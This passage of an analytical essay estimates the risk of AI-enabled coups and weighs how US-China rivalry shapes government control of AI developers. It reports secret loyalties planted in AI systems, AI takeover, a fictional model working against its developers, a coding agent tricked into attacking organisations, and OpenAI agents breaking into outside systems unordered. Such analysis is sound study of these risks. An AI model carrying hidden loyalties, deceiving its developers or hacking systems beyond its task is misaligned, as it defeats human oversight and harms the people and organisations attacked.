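Davidson has given two estimates of the US risk in interviews. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the first in July 2025 as *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*. In it, he guessed that the chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years was "10% or something". Ignoring AI, he put the chance from existing political trends at around 2%, so he thinks AI makes a coup about five times as likely. The episode's page advertises estimates for both 5 and 30 years, but in the transcript he gives a number only for 30.

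He also gave Filan a figure of 10%, without a time limit, and called it "very made up". He thought some steps towards a coup were fairly likely, such as a very small number of companies developing superintelligence. He thought others were less likely, such as an executive deciding to do something as extreme as planting a secret loyalty, and the plan then working. Two uncertain steps at 40% each would give 16%, but he said the total should perhaps be higher because a coup could come from either a company or the executive branch. Both interviews report the same person's rough guess, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

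The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about AI, gives a wider range for company leaders alone. Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, reports that the team's guesses for the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator run from 2% to 20%. Including groups that seize power together would raise the chance. These guesses assume that AI itself doesn't take over. If there were a 10% chance of an AI takeover, which is about what Davidson told Filan he expects, the overall chance of a chief executive becoming dictator would be between 1.8% and 18%.

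The high end of Kastner's 2% to 20% range is well above Davidson's figure for all American actors, even though a chief executive becoming dictator is only one way a coup could happen. The two sources also share much of their reasoning, since Kastner drew heavily on the report by Davidson and colleagues and thanked Davidson for feedback. Kastner's detailed scenario assumes a power-hungry chief executive, and he leaves readers to decide how dubious that assumption is. He considers the scenario only one of several about equally plausible ones, and his range is not the probability of that scenario alone.

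Some readers thought the danger was smaller. A comment on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* argued that subtle political manipulation, such as adjusting social media algorithms, could probably raise a chief executive's odds of becoming world dictator no more than tenfold. The commenter thought the odds without secret loyalties were so low that even a tenfold increase wouldn't make success likely, but had little confidence in the estimate. This criticism doesn't apply to armies with secretly loyal weapons.

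Larger surveys ask a different question. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts over several rounds. On average, they gave power centralisation more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to prevent it. But the survey's definition of power centralisation also covered the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Financial losses above $100 billion could count as catastrophic, so an expert could expect catastrophic harm without expecting anyone to seize a state.

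None of these sources gives a probability for China or splits the risk between stages, although Davidson considers the risk in China very large over the long run. They therefore can't confirm the example's invented percentages. The example's American total is close to Davidson's guesses, but that is no evidence that its numbers are right.

### Whether capability and competition matter more

One could argue that a country's starting point matters little, because the danger comes from AI that can replace soldiers and researchers, and from one developer getting far ahead of the rest, both of which could happen under any political system. Davidson and colleagues partly agree. They say their account applies to both democracies and autocracies, and that the risk is significantly higher if only one project is developing the most advanced AI.

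The first table supports the point about capability, since the American president's rating rises from low to high as AI advances and matches that of China's leader in the last stage. If AI never got past assisting people, nobody could replace an army with it, wherever they started. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which top AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could perform every human task by 2047, but didn't give the same odds to it automating every occupation until 2116. That gap makes it very uncertain when the last stage would arrive, if it does.

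Competition between developers is also a safeguard, and Davidson told Filan that even two labs could provide much of the benefit. For example, one company's AI might control a military robot while the other's could shut it down. A chief executive would then have to corrupt both systems or persuade his competitor to join him.

Competition restrains company leaders much more than it restrains heads of state. Davidson pointed out that several competing companies might find it hard to refuse a president who demanded AI without safeguards, because if one refused, he could turn to another. A president could also buy from five developers and have all five systems put his orders first. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that automation can concentrate power even when no developer has a decisive lead, because people lose the leverage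 they had from doing the work.

The same number of competing developers provides a weaker check in China than in the United States. China has several strong developers, and well over a thousand AI services had completed the official filing by October 2026. But the developers all answer to the same Party-state, so one that found evidence against the leader would have nobody independent to take it to.

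How large the risk is and when it peaks probably depend more on capability than on the starting point. The starting point matters more for who benefits, especially during research automation, when an American company leader could have a chance that a Chinese founder almost certainly wouldn't. It matters much less in the last stage if the American handover succeeds, because each country's head of state would then command its machines. If the handover fails, the difference would last, because only the United States would have company leaders powerful enough to compete with the head of state for control.

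## How rivalry between the two countries changes both paths

American and Chinese leaders take each other's actions into account when deciding how to treat their AI developers. If one government tightens its hold on its developers, the other may conclude that its rival is preparing for conflict and do the same. This could lead American companies to hand over control to the government sooner and make supervision stricter in China, strengthening heads of state and security agencies in both countries.

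### How one government's controls lead to the other's

Suppose American officials start testing models before release because they worry that criminals will use them for hacking. Chinese officials can see that the NSA gets early access to the best American models, but not whether it uses them to defend American networks or to attack Chinese ones. They think it safer to assume the worst, so they give their own security services more access to Chinese labs. American officials notice this, assume the worst in turn, and ask for more control over American developers. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, even if neither wants a fight.

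*AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a paper for the think tank RAND, includes a scenario in which fear of a catastrophe leads the US government to seize control of AI development. Other governments then start their own programmes because they fear being left behind.

The Cairo Review considers such misreading the biggest current danger. The essay says Chinese analysts took Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and its engineers' work inside the NSA, as proof that Washington won't let a company's values override national security once AI becomes strategically vital. They could also point to a former NSA director on OpenAI's board. American AI leaders have compared the risks of their technology to those of nuclear weapons. Chinese officials may hear such comparisons as statements of American policy if they already assume that these companies work closely with the government.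 The essay predicts that they will interpret the withdrawal of Fable 5 in the same way, rather than as mainly a dispute about safety.

American analysts, for their part, often treat state steering as evidence that the Chinese government already effectively controls private labs. The essay considers both interpretations incomplete rather than false. Some of the fear is therefore justified, which makes the feedback harder to stop. The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had tricked its coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Better information about each other's activities might therefore confirm some of the two governments' suspicions.

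Rivalry can also reduce state control. Technology executives used competition with China to argue for a shorter review of new American models, and Trump shortened it. Officials who want access to models and executives who want freedom from rules can both cite this competition. Measures that promise a military or intelligence advantage are the most likely to survive such arguments. Independent audits and limits on officials' own use of AI are harder to justify on these grounds, although they do more to prevent power concentration.

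American chip restrictions can also strengthen the Party-state's hold on Chinese labs. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lab that can't rent computing power abroad depends more on data centres in China, where officials have more influence over who gets to use them.

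Two weeks later, Chinese officials announced that from 29 December exporters would need permits for certain walking robots and the robots' key components and software. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami*, an article on a German investors' website, cites a Reuters report that restrictions on some AI products would follow. The timing would fit retaliation, but officials may also have wanted to protect an industry in which China is strong.

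### *AI 2027* as a worked case

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, follows this kind of rivalry almost month by month. The leading American developer is OpenBrain, and its main Chinese competitor is DeepCent. In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has only about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. China's leader decides that private companies can't catch up alone. He begins to nationalise AI research, gradually merging the best researchers into a group led by DeepCent, and sends most new chips to a vast, heavily guarded site beside a nuclear power station.

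The American government moves later. The Pentagon quietly begins buying directly from OpenBrain in late 2026. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, and the White House responds by adding military and intelligence personnel to the company's security team. The president considers nationalising OpenBrain but is persuaded that this could ruin its research. In October 2027, the press learns that a newer model may be working against its developers, and the government creates a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain.

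The story then has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using the suspect model because DeepCent is only two months behind, and AI eventually takes over. In the other, the committee slows down to build a safer model, and the president uses the Defense Production Act to make OpenBrain's American competitors sell it most of their computing power. Humans keep control of AI in this ending, but that control passes to a handful of people on the committee, giving them extraordinary power.

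By December 2026, China had not begun merging its AI developers into one project, a step that *AI 2027* placed in mid-2026. The developers still competed and published models that foreigners could download. Officials reversed the sale of Manus in April and had reportedly restricted AI researchers' travel by May. These measures kept people and technology in the country but did not combine them.

The American government, by contrast, intervened earlier than in the story, forcing a leading model off the market in June 2026, eight months before the fictional theft. The Cairo Review says officials may have had classified evidence of Chinese access to Mythos, but considers this unlikely to have been their main reason. The government gained influence over the labs largely because of domestic disputes over Fable's safeguards and Anthropic's limits on military use.

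These events are weak evidence for the feedback in *AI 2027*, because each government had its own reasons to act. The scenario did better on the pace of research. In the story, AI doubles the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress shortly before January 2027 and then triples it. In October 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had also about doubled in speed, though it measured how fast the models improved, not progress in algorithms alone. If research keeps accelerating, the conditions that set off the story's American takeover could still arise in 2027.

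### How far apart the two countries are

The gap between the two countries is widest in computing power. In May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had about 15%, according to *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China's efforts to build its own chips were "probably many years behind", but he was defending American export policy at the time.

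The gap between models is narrower. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to publish. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 out of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded six or seven times.

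On a harder test, models had to exploit 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the most capable closed models, which only their developers can run, did so in about half the cases. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the gap would have been smaller for ordinary customers. The tests covered only hacking, and labs in both countries have released stronger models since.

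Even a 10% success rate could be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If ten attempts were independent and nobody noticed the earlier ones, the chance of at least one success would be about 65%. Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

Chinese open-weight models make it harder for any American to keep exclusive access to powerful AI. If people can download a model a few months behind the best, a president or chief executive who withholds the best one has a smaller advantage over everyone else. Kimi K3, one of these models, is so large that running it takes expensive hardware, so being able to download it mostly helps companies, universities and other governments. Chinese officials could end this competition by forbidding developers to publish new weights, but they couldn't recall copies already downloaded.

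Chinese open-weight models give American officials a reason to be careful with their new powers. The Cairo Review argues that the withdrawal of Fable made these models more attractive abroad, because users want a model that Washington can't suddenly take away. Each intervention like this could therefore lose American developers customers and influence.

A narrow gap between American and Chinese AI makes the theft of a single model or the loss of a few months look more damaging in Washington, which strengthens the case for guarding the labs closely and removing rules that slow them down. In Beijing, the narrow gap suggests that private developers are keeping up, so officials have less reason to replace them with a state project.

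A wide American lead might push China to centralise AI research and make American leaders more willing to negotiate. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China's leader centralises research because the country has fallen behind, and according to The Cairo Review, a dangerous American breakthrough might have the same effect in reality. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more leeway to approve talks about AI.

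So no gap, whatever its size, is likely to reassure both governments. Automated research would make this worse, because a three-month lead would matter more if each month brought more progress. American company leaders would be especially vulnerable if the gap narrowed suddenly, since officials could blame them for losing the lead, while Chinese founders would be most vulnerable if it widened.

### Whether the two systems are converging

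The two countries may be converging, since both governments now supervise privately owned developers and neither has seized a leading one. American officials have gained early access to models and shown that they can stop a release. China still needs private companies. An essay in the Cairo Review cites a 2025 law that reaffirmed their place in the economy, and official plans to attract talented researchers, reform their pay and let them move more easily between companies and research institutes. It argues that the two countries face the same problem of how to control a technology that is both a commercial product and a weapon without ruining the companies that make it.

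The main argument against convergence is that American developers can still resist the government. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won one of its two cases, and voters gave control of Congress to the president's opponents in November. American developers also rely much less on the state for money. Segal compares more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. He thinks the Communist Party is clearly in charge in China, while the United States has not decided whether companies or the state should govern AI.

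Private money is a weaker protection than courts or elections. Intel had private shareholders too, but its chief executive agreed to give the government 10% of the company within days of Trump calling for him to resign. An investor may also prefer that a company give in to the president rather than lose government contracts.

The American and Chinese governments are becoming more alike in how they influence AI developers, mostly because the American government has changed. They still differ greatly in what can stop officials from abusing that influence, and this difference matters more for power concentration. The difference may not last, because rivalry with China also puts pressure on American courts and Congress. Judges are often reluctant to overrule a president on national security, and legislators may fear that voters will blame them for helping a foreign rival.

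### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

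The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The next day, Bessent announced that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

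That agreement did not appear in any written statement after the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent risks and keep AI under human control, without mentioning limits on military systems. The article also cites a narrower precedent from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

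Officials planned another session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and AI regulation was reportedly on the agenda.

The incident channel could help if one side mistook an accident for an attack. OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in 2026 without anyone ordering them to. If such agents entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might assume that the American government had sent them. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation if the Chinese side believed it. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP, in comments published by The Straits Times, that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* listed similar questions for the November session, including how quickly each side must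 report an incident and what happens if it doesn't.

Neither government would learn from an emergency channel why the other was tightening its control over AI developers. Bessent's proposal to exchange methods for testing models before release, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), could help more. If Chinese experts knew what American reviewers look for, they might be less inclined to see every review as military preparation. But the main American test is classified, and attackers could also use a detailed account of how well a model can hack. According to the Cairo Review, the talks will probably help with crises but leave the race largely unchanged.

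The race continued during the talks. The Commerce Department issued its new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the day after the meeting Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) also reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Such a command doesn't necessarily conflict with the Shenzhen agreement, because neither government has said which actions count as major or how much a human must do. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments also haven't explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

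Even a precise and well-monitored version of the agreement would do little to prevent a coup. It would reduce the risk that a machine starts a war by itself, but it doesn't specify how many people must approve an operation or whether any of them could refuse. A US president or Xi could personally approve every order to an army of obedient machines and still comply with the agreement.
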